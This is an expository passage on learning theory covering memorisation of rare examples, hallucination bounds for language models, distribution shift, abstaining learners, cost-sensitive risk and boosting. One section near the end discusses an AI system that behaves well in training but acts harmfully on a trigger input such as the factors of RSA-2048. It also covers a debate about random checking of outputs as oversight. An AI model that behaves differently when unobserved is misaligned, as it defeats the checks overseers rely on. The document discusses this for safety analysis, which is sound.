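In one learning problem, each group has fixed values for some yes/no attributes, while the remaining attributes vary at random among its members. The learner must assign new inputs to groups. Suppose a group fixes 100 of 1,000 attributes. With one example from the group, the learner cannot tell the 100 fixed attributes from the 900 accidental ones, so it needs to remember all 1,000. A second example would rule out about 450 of the accidental attributes, because the two members would differ on them. After eleven examples,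 about one accidental attribute would still look fixed.

Brown and colleagues prove that for some problems with m examples of d attributes each, every learner whose error is close to the lowest possible must store an amount of information about its sample proportional to md. Most of this information is irrelevant to the task. With enough data, or exact knowledge of the distribution, a far smaller model would be just as accurate. The proofs assume that groups in the data are independent of one another, which simplifies real text and images considerably. They expect weaker versions to hold without that assumption, as long as each example mixes useful and irrelevant details and the learner cannot separate them.

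The theorem is about how much information a model contains, not how easily someone could extract it. In experiments with artificial data, however, Brown and colleagues recovered singletons from simple classifiers by searching for inputs that a classifier assigned to a given group with high confidence.

### Why larger models retain rare tasks

Feldman's best learner can store every label, but a real network has limited capacity and may lose what it has learned. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) examined how this depends on network size in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. In their simplified theory, a network keeps the features that reduce its average error most, and a feature's value is its strength multiplied by the frequency of its task. A small network uses its capacity for features of common tasks. It may learn something from a rare example, but updates for common tasks overwrite this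 before the next rare example arrives. A larger network has enough capacity to learn the common tasks well, after which their updates become weak and overwrite less of what it learned from rare examples.

Huang and colleagues then trained OLMo language models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with examples of two artificial tasks. One task was to compare tokens according to a hidden ordering, and the other was modular addition. The examples appeared at rates ranging from about 1,000 per training batch to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rarer versions of the tasks, and they also did better on examples held back from training.

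Timing mattered as well as frequency. Models did worse when 100 examples of the comparison task arrived together every 100 batches than when one arrived in each batch, even though the total was the same. Updates from ordinary text often overlapped with the direction that mattered for the task in a model with 20 million parameters, but the average overlap was close to zero in a model with a billion.

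These tasks recur, so the experiments do not test inputs seen only once. They do show that a learner can fail on rare inputs because it doesn't retain the examples, even when its data contain enough of them. The formulas for missing mass omit this source of error. Huang and colleagues did not test models above 4 billion parameters or extremely low frequencies. They also note that making a task more frequent in the data may take fewer resources than using a larger model.

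### False statements by language models

A language model often has to produce facts that it has seen once or not at all. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, derive a lower bound on the resulting rate of hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. The bound applies to arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the year *The Shining* was published as an example. Arithmetic is not arbitrary, because a model can learn its rules.

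The argument assumes that all training statements are true and that the model is calibrated. Calibration here means that if we group statements by the probability the model gives them, each group has the same total probability in the model's output as in the source of the training text.

1. By the Good–Turing estimate, the missing mass is close to the share of training facts that appear exactly once.
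2. A calibrated model must give statements outside its training data at least about that much probability in total.
3. The model has no way to tell which of these statements are true, and false ones vastly outnumber true ones. Nearly all of that probability therefore goes to false statements.

The rate of false statements is then at least the share of facts seen only once, minus the model's miscalibration and some terms that are small when the training set is large and few plausible statements are true. If half of the posts about what people had for lunch appear only once, about half of the model's statements about people's lunches should be false.

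In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extend the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". If 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training data, a model that has had only its initial training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full bound is 20% minus the model's miscalibration, 2/364 and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples and 364 is the number of wrong answers for each birthday. With 10,000 examples the bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing. With 100 million it guarantees an error rate of at least about 18% for a perfectly calibrated model. They also prove that a calibrated model can come close to the bound, so calibration alone does not force a much higher error rate.

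Kalai and colleagues say that errors are inevitable only for base models, which have had only their initial training on text. They agree that a model could avoid all such errors by repeating its training text or by answering "I don't know" to everything. But initial training rewards accurate prediction of text, which pushes a model towards calibration. Later training can teach it to abstain, but most tests give no credit for abstaining, so a model that guesses scores higher. Kalai and colleagues propose that test instructions state a confidence threshold t and that a model lose t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, and guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% sure.

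Giving up calibration does not by itself prevent false statements. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. They prove, under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions about facts, that any model with some innovation will very probably produce false statements, whether or not it is calibrated. A model without innovation can only repeat what it has seen. Kalai and Vempala's bound becomes vacuous for large training sets unless one adds a further assumption, but Das and Srivastava's does not. More data therefore cannot remove the errors as long as the model keeps producing new statements.

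The most questionable assumption in this line of work is that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays, but not for facts that a model could infer from others. Kalai and Vempala point out that their bound does not explain invented article titles, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination, because most real titles appear many times in the training data. The bound is convincing for isolated facts, but it does not estimate a model's overall error rate.

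### The price of fitting and the price of not fitting

Some singletons have wrong labels, and a learner that fits them repeats the mistake for the whole group. Fitting is still the better choice if the observed label is more likely to be right than any other. In the 1,001-type example, fitting the singletons reduces the expected error by 1.84 percentage points compared with guessing if every label is correct, and by 1.47 points if 10% of the labels are wrong.

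Whether to fit the label of an input seen only once depends on how well other examples predict that label. Suppose that a rule learned from thousands of customers is right 95% of the time when it predicts "no default". It makes this prediction for a singleton whose label is "default". If 10% of labels are wrong, the chance that the "default" label is correct is only 0.045/(0.045 + 0.095), or 32%, so the learner should trust the rule. Feldman's argument for fitting noisy labels is therefore strongest for inputs whose labels are hard to predict from the rest of the data.

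In *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) object that current theory does not distinguish unusual but valid examples from noise. They want learners to memorise the valid examples and suppress the noise. That would be better than fitting everything, but Feldman's argument implies that, to tell them apart, the learner would need more information than a single sighting provides, such as a second check of the label. Li and colleagues also warn that memorising unusual examples can make a model easier to fool with small, deliberate changes to its inputs.

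Privacy is a more serious problem. An attacker may be able to work out whether a person's record was in the training data. Brown and colleagues point out that the examples a learner most needs to memorise, unique members of small groups, are also the most likely to be sensitive. The usual protection is differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can change the learner's output.

Feldman shows that this protection limits accuracy on singletons. Suppose that changing one training label can change the probability of any prediction by a factor of at most 1.1. If the labels are yes/no and cannot be predicted from anything else, the learner will be right about a singleton at most 55% of the time. In the 1,001-type example, its expected error is at least 3.5%, almost as high as if it ignored the singletons.

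This added error affects small groups more. Feldman calculates it for a learner whose memorisation value is at most ½, with ten possible labels and Zipf frequencies. The "types" in the table are the kinds of input within one group of people.

| Types in the group | Training examples from the group | Lowest achievable error | Extra error from limited memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5% |
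| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5% |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1% |

If a bank has 50,000 customers from one group and 10,000 from another that is just as varied, the same privacy limit lowers accuracy more than twice as much for the smaller group. A group of equal size but greater variety also loses about twice as much accuracy. Feldman cites experiments in which researchers saw the same pattern when they trained models with differential privacy or compressed them to save memory. As one remedy, Feldman suggests relaxing the privacy limit for the groups that lose most, but their members would then face a greater risk of exposure.

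## Carrying a guarantee over to a different input distribution

A distribution-free guarantee holds for any input distribution, provided that training and use share it. It does not cover a bank that trains a rule on one population of customers and applies it to another. The finite-class proof uses the probability of a rule's error region twice, as the rule's error rate and as the chance that a training draw exposes a mistake. If training inputs follow D but inputs in use follow a different distribution D′, the error rate in use is the region's probability under D′, while the chance of exposing a mistake is its probability under D. A training sample of 500 will probably miss a region with probability 0.01% under D, so the learner may return a rule that is wrong about all of it. If half of the inputs under D′ come from that region, the rule's error in use is at least 50%.

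*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a system trained before 2019 to find abnormal lung scans. It may miss abnormalities due to COVID-19, because its training data contained none.

### The largest density ratio

The simplest repair assumes covariate shift, which means that the probabilities of the inputs change but their correct labels do not. Suppose also that no input is more than W times as probable in use as it was in training, so that W is the largest density ratio. Adding up the probabilities of all the inputs that a rule gets wrong gives

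error in use ≤ W × error in training.

To guarantee an error of at most ε in use, the learner needs an error of at most ε/W on the training distribution. In the realizable case, this takes about W times as many examples.

If only the rare types in the 1,001-type example appear in use, all equally often, each has a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.0001. W is therefore 10, and the expected error rises from 1.84% to at most 18.4%. The bound is exact here because the learner makes errors only on rare types, and the ratio is 10 for each of them.

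W grows if D′ concentrates on fewer inputs. If only the 368 or so types missing from the sample arrive, W is about 27 and the error is 50%. If only one rare type arrives, W is 10,000 and the bound is far above 100%. The expected error is still 18.4% if the choice of type doesn't depend on the sample. But someone who found a type that the rule gets wrong could raise the error to 100% by sending only that type.

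The bound gives no limit at all if some inputs in use had no probability in training, because W is then infinite. The bank can treat such inputs separately. For any number c,

error in use ≤ c × error in training + the probability in use of inputs with a ratio above c.

Suppose 1% of inputs in use belong to a new type and the rest follow D. With c = 0.99, the limit is 1.8% + 1%, or 2.8%. The added 1% covers the case where the learner is wrong about every input of the new type. Reducing that 1% would require an assumption that links the new labels to the old ones.

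Theorists often assume that any input that can occur in use can also occur in training. This assumption helps little with rare inputs, because even an input with a training probability of one in a billion satisfies it.

### Importance weighting

If the bank knows the density ratio w(x) of every input, it can multiply each training mistake by the ratio for that input. The average of the weighted mistakes is then an unbiased estimate of the error in use, because D(x) × w(x) = D′(x). A learner can return the rule with the lowest weighted error instead of the one with the lowest ordinary error.

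Weighting matters when no rule in H labels every input correctly and the learner has to choose which inputs to favour. It makes no difference to a learner that stores every label. In the 1,001-type example, weighting does not supply labels for the types missing from the sample, so the expected error on rare types stays at 18.4%.

Weighting does let the bank estimate that error from labelled examples held back from training. If only rare types arrive in use, each rare type has weight 10 and the common type has weight 0, so only about 1,000 of 10,000 held-back examples count. The typical error of the estimate is 1.3 percentage points, compared with 0.4 if all 10,000 had come from D′. As a rule of thumb, m weighted examples give about the same accuracy as m/w examples from D′, where w is the average squared weight, which is 10 here.

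Large weights can also make an estimate look better than it is. If the only type that arrives in use is a rare one with weight 10,000, 37% of held-back samples contain no example of it and give an estimated error of zero. The bank can catch this by checking the average weight, which should be close to 1 but is 0 in such a sample. An average that stays below 1 in large samples means that some inputs in use never occur in training. The bank should also be wary if a few examples account for most of the total weight.

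Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing to any diverse distribution*, prove a bound for learners that weight their data towards an even distribution. One term of the bound is proportional to the largest weight. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, this term is 4.9 percentage points if the largest weight is 1 and 49 points if it is 10. They suggest capping the weights, which shrinks this term but leaves the weighted data further from the intended distribution.

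The bank usually has to estimate the weights as well, from unlabelled inputs. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) describe the sample sizes needed for weighting as very unrealistic. They also show that weighting can make the learner's choice of rule worse. In a version of their example, training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each rule in H outputs yes below some threshold and no above it. The correct label is yes below 0.7, no from 0.7 to 0.9, and yes above 0.9. Without weights, the learner chooses the threshold 0.7 and mislabels 10% of inputs.

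Now suppose every input in use is above 0.9. If the correct label there is still yes, the unweighted rule is always wrong, while weighting leads the learner to "always yes", which is always right. If the labels above 0.9 have changed to no, the unweighted rule is always right and the weighted one is always wrong. The bank has the same labelled training examples and unlabelled inputs from use in both cases.

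### The discrepancy bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a bound that applies even if some labels change or the two distributions do not overlap:

error in use ≤ error in training + discrepancy + λ.

The discrepancy is the largest difference, over all pairs of rules in H, between how often the two rules disagree in training and how often they disagree in use. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error in training and error in use that any single rule in H can achieve, and h* is the rule that achieves it. The proof for a learned rule h takes three steps.

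1. If h is wrong about an input in use, either h* is also wrong about it or the two rules disagree. So the error of h in use is at most the error of h* in use plus the probability that they disagree in use.
2. They disagree in use at most as often as in training, plus the discrepancy.
3. In training they disagree only where one of them is wrong, so at most as often as the sum of their training errors.

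The two errors of h* add up to λ, which gives the bound.

The bank can estimate the discrepancy without labels for the inputs seen in use. It marks each input as coming from training or from use, then trains a classifier to tell the two apart. Each candidate classifier is a region where two rules in H disagree. The better the classifier does, the larger the discrepancy. Finding the best classifier is computationally intractable for most classes, so researchers approximate it. The proven margin for sampling error is also large, about 19 percentage points for income thresholds with 10,000 unlabelled inputs from each distribution and 95% confidence. If a region grows from 0.01% of inputs to 1%, the change is much smaller than that margin, but a rule that is wrong only in that region would make a hundred times as many errors.

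In the 1,001-type example, H contains every labelling, so the discrepancy is the total variation distance, which is the largest change in the probability of any set of types. The labels do not change, so λ is zero.

| Inputs in use | Expected error | Density-ratio bound | Discrepancy bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only rare types | 18.4% | 18.4% | 91.8% |
| Rare types twice as common | 3.7% | 3.7% | 11.8% |
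| Only the common type | practically 0 | 2.0% | 11.8% |
| 1% of a new type, the rest as in training | 2.3% | none | 2.8% |

The density ratio is more useful when familiar inputs become more or less common, and the discrepancy is more useful when a small share of inputs is new. The discrepancy bound also improves when H is small. For example, if the bank recorded incomes in odd numbers of pounds during training and even numbers in use, no income would occur in both and W would be infinite. But any two thresholds would disagree on nearly the same share of incomes in training as in use, so the discrepancy would be close to zero.

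A small discrepancy is no protection if λ is large. In an extreme case from *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, the training inputs are odd-numbered and all have the label no, while the inputs in use are even-numbered and all have the label yes. A rule that always answers no makes no errors in training but gets every input in use wrong. Stavropoulos (2026) points out in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* that λ cannot in general be estimated without labels from use, and that weighting the training data to reduce the discrepancy can raise λ by any amount. The bank may therefore not learn that λ is large until labels from use arrive. Loukas and colleagues cite an empirical study in which Vedantam and colleagues concluded that the theory is of little use for predicting accuracy in practice.

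Stavropoulos improves the bound for the agnostic case. If the same rule h* is the best in H in training and in use, with an error of 5% each time, λ is 10%. A learner that minimises its training error then has a guarantee of 15% plus the discrepancy. Stavropoulos removes the extra 5% by instead seeking a rule that, for every f in H, disagrees with f in use no more often than f is wrong in training. Applied to h*, this condition limits the error in use to λ, and a learner can check it without labels from use. Standard methods exceed the limit on disagreement by at most the discrepancy, so the guarantee becomes 10% plus the discrepancy.

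### What no learner can do without labels from use

A small discrepancy and a small λ are together enough for learning. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues show that covariate shift with only one of these conditions is not enough, even for a cleverer learner. For any learner and any amount of data, they construct a case in which the learner has at least a 50% chance of an error of 50% or more.

The construction uses interleaved inputs like the even and odd incomes above. The inputs that occur in use are all labeled yes in one version and all labeled no in the other. Covariate shift holds in both versions because no input occurs in both training and use. The learner gets the same training data in both, and any rule's error rates in the two versions add up to 100%, so its error rate is at least 50% in one of them. Ben-David and colleagues note that the outcome would be the same if each input that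 occurs in use had a very small probability in training instead of zero. With a sample of realistic size, an input that is rare enough in training helps the learner no more than one that never occurs.

More data from the new distribution can help, but the amount needed may be very large. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) shows that even under very strong assumptions about how the two distributions are related, the total sample size needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, though, most of the sample can be unlabelled inputs from the new distribution, and the number of labelled examples needed is only what the VC dimension normally requires.

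### Learners that may decline to answer

*Learning When to Stop* (2026) concludes that a distribution-free guarantee under arbitrary shift must either assume some structure or let the learner abstain on some inputs. Two models take the second approach. Both give the learner labelled examples from D and unlabelled inputs from D′, and in their basic form they assume that the correct labels stay the same.

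Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, introduced TDS learning, in which the learner may reject the whole set of inputs from use. Two conditions must hold, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

- If the learner accepts, the rule it returns has error at most ε in use.
- If D′ is the same as D, the learner accepts.

Without the second condition, a learner could simply reject everything.

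In the 1,001-type example, a TDS learner only has to count the inputs whose types were absent from the training data. Let ε = 5%, and suppose the learner receives 10,000 unlabelled inputs from use. It accepts if fewer than 4.5% of them belong to such types. Without a shift, the share is about 3.7% and the learner accepts. If only rare types arrive, the share is about 37% and it rejects. This test needs no density ratio. For other classes, the learner can count the inputs from use on which the rules that fit the training data disagree.

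A TDS learner is only required to accept when the distributions are identical, so it may reject because of a tiny, harmless shift. Later "tolerant" versions require it to accept whenever the total variation distance between them is small.

Goldwasser and colleagues had earlier introduced PQ learning (P and Q are their names for the two distributions), in which the learner can abstain on individual inputs. The learner returns a rule and a set of inputs on which it will not answer. With probability at least 1 − δ, its chance of answering wrongly on an input met in use must be at most ε, and so must its chance of abstaining on an input from D. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) explains that without the second condition, a learner that always abstained would qualify.

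The definition does not limit abstention in use, since a learner that faces only unfamiliar inputs should abstain on all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the abstention rate in use is at most the rate in training plus the total variation distance. The same argument as for errors also bounds it by W times the rate in training. In the 1,001-type example, a learner that abstains only on unseen types would abstain on 3.7% of inputs from the original distribution and on 37% if only rare types arrive.

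The learner needs the unlabelled inputs because a single mistake can become common. If an adversary finds one image that a filter for explicit content gets wrong, they can send it repeatedly. A learner that decided when to abstain before seeing any inputs from use could not respond. With those inputs, it can detect a suspicious cluster, as the main algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues does.

1. Train a rule h on the labelled examples.
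2. Look for another rule in H that agrees with h on the training inputs but disagrees with it on many inputs from use.
3. Abstain wherever the two rules disagree, and repeat until no such rule is left.

The target is a rule in H that agrees with the training labels, so once the search finds nothing more, h and the target can disagree on only a few of the remaining inputs seen in use.

With m examples and VC dimension d, the error and abstention rates are on the order of √(d/m), up to logarithmic factors. Each round removes at least a fraction ε of the inputs that arise in use, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. Each round also adds about d/m to the abstention rate in training, for a total of at most about d/(mε). Setting this total equal to ε gives ε = √(d/m). For d = 10 and ε = 1%, the learner needs on the order of 100,000 examples, compared with 1,000 in ordinary realizable learning. Goldwasser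 and colleagues prove that no PQ learner can improve on this rate in general. If the best shared rule has an error of η in both training and use, no learner can guarantee that errors and abstentions together stay below the order of √η, which is 10% for η = 1%.

A version of the method was trained on lower-case handwritten letters only and then tested in two ways. In one test, an adversary repeated letters that the classifier got wrong. In the other, the data mixed unfamiliar upper-case letters with lower-case ones. The method was highly accurate on the letters it classified, and most of those it rejected were adversarial or upper-case.

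Abstaining can also cause harm. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using PQ learning where the training data under-represent some people, as with commercial programs that classified gender poorly from photographs of darker-skinned faces. Rejecting some groups more often than others can also be unfair, and they recommend collecting more diverse data or not using machine learning at all. In the 1,001-type example, every abstention falls on a rare type. A bank using such a learner would have to decide about those customers in some other way.

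### Equivalence and efficient algorithms

With unlimited computing time, the method above works for any class of finite VC dimension, but step 2 is often intractable. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) showed that PQ learning is exactly as hard as reliable learning, an existing model in which noise affects only one of the two labels. Even for conjunctions, a fast reliable learner would give a fast PAC learner for DNF formulas, which are true when at least one of several conjunctions is true. Researchers have looked for a fast DNF learner for decades and widely believe that none exists.

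For learners that must work for every training distribution, rejecting a whole set of inputs, as a TDS learner does, is no easier than deciding about each one, as a PQ learner does. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* by showing that any efficient TDS learner can be used to build an efficient PQ learner.

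1. Run the TDS learner. If it accepts, use its rule and never abstain.
2. If it rejects, it has told a set of m inputs from use apart from a set of m training inputs. Replace the training inputs with inputs from use one at a time. The chance of acceptance falls over the m replacements, so at least one of them accounts for 1/m of the fall or more. This gives a weak test that can tell a single input from use from a single training input slightly better than chance.
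3. Use such tests to divide the inputs into regions, and run the TDS learner again within each region. Continue until the learner accepts in a region or almost all of the region's probability comes from only one of the two distributions.
4. Answer with the TDS learner's rule in regions where it accepts. Abstain in regions that consist almost entirely of inputs from use. In regions that consist almost entirely of training inputs, any answer will do, because they hardly ever occur in use.

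The known obstacles to PQ learning therefore apply to TDS learning too, even for halfspaces (the linear separators of earlier sections). One way to avoid them is to let the learner ask for labels. Klivans and colleagues give an efficient PQ learner for halfspaces that makes no assumption about either distribution. However, it can query the label of any input that could occur in training, before it sees the inputs from use.

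The other way is to assume that the training distribution has a known, simple form, such as a bell curve in every direction or independent fair coin tosses, while allowing any distribution in use. The 2023 paper on TDS learning takes this approach by matching moments, which are averages of products of a few attributes. The learner rejects if the moments of the inputs seen in use differ from those of D. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training labels and answers with the polynomial's sign.

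The guarantee carries over for rules that have sandwiching polynomials, which are two polynomials, one never above the rule and the other never below it. If the average gap between them is small under D and the moments of the inputs in use match those of D, the average gap is also small in use. An ordinary approximation would not be enough, because it can be accurate on average under D but badly wrong on rare inputs, and a shift could make those inputs common.

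Learning can take far longer when the learner must also check for a shift in the input distribution. For monotone functions, in which turning an attribute on never changes a yes to a no, PAC learners for n fair-coin attributes run in time about 2^√n for a fixed error, but every TDS learner needs time exponential in n. For n = 100, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors in the exponents, the PAC learner takes about a thousand steps and the TDS learner about 10^30.

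Several papers in 2026 made these methods faster. *Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2026) reduced the degree of the sandwiching polynomials for rules that combine k halfspaces from exponential in k to about k^5. PQ learners still needed the average squared gap between the polynomials to be small. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) proved that a small average gap is enough, which the earlier paper had left open. For DNF formulas with s conjunctions over n fair-coin attributes, the running time fell from roughly n^√s to n^(log² s). Neither running time is practical for large s, but the new one is close to the best known for ordinary PAC learning.

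Their method relies on a weaker form of the density-ratio condition. It requires the average of any nonnegative low-degree polynomial to be at most R times as high in use as in training, both over inputs the rule labels yes and over those it labels no, but it doesn't limit the ratio for every input. The error in use is then at most about R times the sum of the training error and λ. If some polynomial violates the condition, the learner abstains on the inputs where that polynomial is large, which are much more common in use than in training, and then checks the condition again.

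In the agnostic guarantee, a lower abstention rate weakens the bound on the learner's error in use. If the learner may abstain on a share η of training inputs, the bound includes certain training errors divided by η. When η is 10% and the best training error and the shared rule's training error are both 1%, this part of the bound is 20%.

### Choosing the training distribution

So far the bank has had to accept its training distribution. If it can choose which customers to label, it may do better by training on a distribution that differs from the one it will face in use. In the 1,001-type example, all but one of the roughly 9,000 draws of the common type are redundant. If the learner instead draws all types equally often, its expected error on the original distribution falls from 1.84% to about 0.0023%, the figure found earlier for equally likely types. The expected error is the same on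 any other distribution over these types, including one with only rare types, because every type is equally likely to be missing from the training sample.

The density-ratio bound does not reflect this. The common type is about 900 times as probable in use as in the even training distribution, so the bound is 2.1%. It must hold even if all the errors fall on the common type.

Sampling customer types evenly saves labels, but the bank still has to find customers of each type. It must look through about 100,000 customers to find ten of a type with probability 0.0001, though it can leave most of them unlabelled. It must also be able to recognise a customer's type before it knows the label.

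Loukas and colleagues give a more general argument for even sampling. They consider a rule's highest error under any sufficiently diverse distribution, meaning one whose entropy is within γ of the maximum. If a learner can reach the same average error whatever distribution it trains on, training on the even distribution gives the best guarantee, and the learner need not know γ.

The guarantee is still weak for a distribution as uneven as the one in the 1,001-type example. A rule that is wrong only about the common type has an error of 0.1% under even sampling and 90% under the original distribution, where their bound allows up to 95%. They add that the theorem doesn't account for the learner's built-in preferences or the effects of a finite sample, and that it matters less if unlabelled inputs from actual use are available. Even sampling can also mislead a learner when no rule in H fits every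 type, because the learner may get the common type wrong in order to get a few rare ones right.

A mismatch between the training and test distributions can even be necessary. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (Pérez-Guijarro, 2025) shows that, if one-way functions exist, matching the two distributions is not always best for polynomial-time learners that can adapt to whatever training distribution they get. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and much of cryptography depends on them.

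In the construction, each rule is a function with a secret key of n bits. Without the key, the function's labels look random to any efficient learner, except on n special inputs, whose labels are the bits of the key.

1. In use, all 2^n inputs are equally likely. For n = 100, the special inputs have a total probability of about 10^−28, so a learner that trains on the same distribution will practically never see one. Its error stays close to 50%.
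2. If training draws only from the 100 special inputs, about 760 draws are enough to see all of them with 95% confidence. The learner then knows the key and can compute every other label.

The rarest inputs are therefore the only ones worth training on, even though mistakes on them would add almost nothing to the overall error. The theorem holds only because the learner's computing time is limited. By the finite-class formula, about 1,450 uniformly drawn examples would be enough for an error of 5%, but the learner might have to search through 2^100 keys to find a consistent rule.

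Pérez-Guijarro's first version of the theorem encoded information in the training probabilities. The version above avoids this by using only distributions that an efficient program can sample from, but it still relies on a few inputs being far more informative than the rest. Pérez-Guijarro leaves open whether more natural examples exist. The result shows that matching the training and test distributions is not always best, but it doesn't give a bank a way to find a better training distribution.

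### Failures that are rare in training but common in use

Writers on AI safety apply the same reasoning to catastrophic behaviour. An AI system may behave well on nearly all of its training inputs and disastrously on a few that almost never occur there. These few barely affect the average error, but they can become probable as the inputs in use move away from the training data. On inputs outside the training distribution, any behaviour is compatible with zero training error. The system's behaviour there depends on which of the many rules that fit its data the training process selects.

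A more worrying case is a system that can tell training from use. A standard example is a model that behaves well until it receives the factors of RSA-2048, a number too large for anyone to factor yet. That input has practically no probability in training, so no density-ratio bound covers it. Dropping the assumption of independent draws from a fixed distribution would not be enough to solve the problem. Some theories of prediction already do this, and under them a harmful rule could still behave like a harmless one until a mistake had serious consequences.

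These arguments show that good average performance in training does not rule out this behavior, but they do not show that any particular system will behave this way.

AI safety researchers have also disagreed about how much they can learn from validation, which means testing a learner on examples it did not train on. The failure rate in validation is evidence about the failure rate in use if the inputs in both come independently from the same distribution. One side argued that this condition never strictly holds, because validation and use happen at different times and a system might detect the difference. That side proposed checking a random selection of the system's outputs in use. Then the system cannot behave well only when it is being checked, unless it can predict which outputs will be checked.

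The other side replied that this is ordinary validation under another name. Choosing outputs at random to check splits the inputs in use into checked and unchecked groups with the same distribution, and the usual theorem applies to them. Both sides came to agree that the guarantee holds even if the training data does not match the inputs in use. Training data that matches the validation data makes good results more likely, but the results are trustworthy because the validation data matches the inputs in use.

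They still differed over what counts as a check. The first side wanted to let a person accept an answer because the system had justified it convincingly, which would make checks possible where nobody can work out the right answer independently. The other side doubted that a convincing justification implies a correct answer. If it does not, a system could pass every check and still be wrong.

Both sides also accepted that random checks give only an average-case guarantee. If the bank checks 1% of its decisions at random, a failure that happens once has a 99% chance of going unchecked, and even a check that catches the first failure comes too late if that failure is catastrophic.

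## Training when errors on rare inputs cost more

The error rate counts every mistake equally. Suppose that a mistake about an ordinary personal loan costs the bank 1 unit, while a mistake about a large business loan, which is rare, costs 1,000. A rule that is wrong about 1% of applications, all for personal loans, costs an average of 0.01 units per application. A rule that is wrong about only 0.1% of applications, all for large business loans, costs an average of 1 unit per application, which is a hundred times as much even though its error rate is ten times lower.

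### Cost-weighted risk

Let c(x) be the cost of a wrong prediction on input x. The cost-weighted risk of a rule h is its average cost per input:

risk(h) = the sum of D(x) × c(x) over all inputs x that h gets wrong.

If no mistake costs more than C, the risk is at most C times the error. To guarantee a risk of at most r, a learner can aim for an error of r/C, so the finite-class formula becomes

m ≥ (C/r)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

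For conjunctions over 20 attributes, 500 examples are enough to keep the risk to 0.05 if every mistake has a loss of 1. If some mistakes have a loss of 1,000, the sample-size formula gives 500,000 examples. In the agnostic case, the sample size from Hoeffding's inequality grows with the square of the largest loss, so raising that loss from 1 to 1,000 multiplies the sample size by a million.

A bank that knows the costs can save labels by changing its training distribution, much as importance weighting does for a shift. Let c̄ be the average of c(x) under D. The cost-weighted distribution D_c gives each input the probability D(x)c(x)/c̄, and

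risk(h) = c̄ × (error of h under D_c).

If large business loans make up 0.1% of applications, c̄ is about 2, and these loans make up half of D_c. A risk of 0.05 then corresponds to an error of 2.5% under D_c, which requires about 1,000 labelled examples. To draw from D_c, the bank keeps each application with probability c(x)/C, so it keeps every large business loan and about one personal loan in a thousand. It has to look through about 500,000 applications but needs labels only for the 1,000 it keeps.

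In the 1,001-type example, suppose a mistake costs 1,000 on a rare type and 1 on the common type. The expected error of 1.84% then becomes an expected cost of 18.4 per input. Reducing the expected cost to 1 takes about 39,000 draws from D. Under D_c, the common type has probability 0.9% and each rare type about 0.1%, so about 3,900 draws from D_c are enough.

Costs can also depend on the kind of mistake. In *Of Dice and Games*, Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2024) point out that PAC theory has mostly ignored such differences, although missing a serious illness is usually much worse than a false alarm. Suppose a missed default costs 1,000 and a wrongly refused loan costs 1. Predicting with a fair coin costs 500 on average for each customer who would default. A coin that predicts "default" with probability 1,000/1,001 has an expected cost of just under 1, whether or not the customer would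 default. In general, if the two costs are a and b, the best biased coin guarantees an expected cost of ab/(a + b).

If the learner in the 1,001-type example uses this coin for unseen types, its expected cost is about 0.04 per input. With a fair coin, the expected cost would be about 9 if half of the unseen types were labelled "default". A learner can therefore avoid most of the cost of missing data when one of the two possible mistakes has a low cost, but not when both have a high cost, as in the earlier example where any mistake on a rare type cost 1,000.

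For inputs the learner has seen, the bank should predict "default" whenever the estimated chance of default is above 1/1,001. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* proves how to change the proportion of negative examples so that an ordinary learner makes such decisions. But it also argues that this change has little effect on the rules some standard methods produce.

### Boosting

Any distribution-free learner can train on D_c without modification, because its guarantee holds for every input distribution. Boosting uses this property repeatedly to turn a weak learner, whose rules are only slightly better than guessing, into an accurate one. The best-known boosting method is AdaBoost, by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire.

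1. Give all training examples equal weight.
2. Run the weak learner on the weighted examples and measure the weighted error e of its rule.
3. Increase the weight of every example that the rule got wrong by a factor of (1 − e)/e relative to the others. For e = 0.4, the factor is 1.5.
4. Repeat from step 2. At the end, take a vote in which each rule's say is proportional to ln((1 − e)/e).

After step 3, the examples that the latest rule got wrong carry exactly half the total weight. The same rule would now do no better than a coin flip, so the weak learner has to find a different one. If e never exceeds 0.4, the share of training examples that the vote gets wrong shrinks by at least 2% per round. With 10,000 examples, it falls below one in 10,000 after about 450 rounds, so the vote is then right about every example, including the singletons. To account for costs, the bank can start with weights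 proportional to them.

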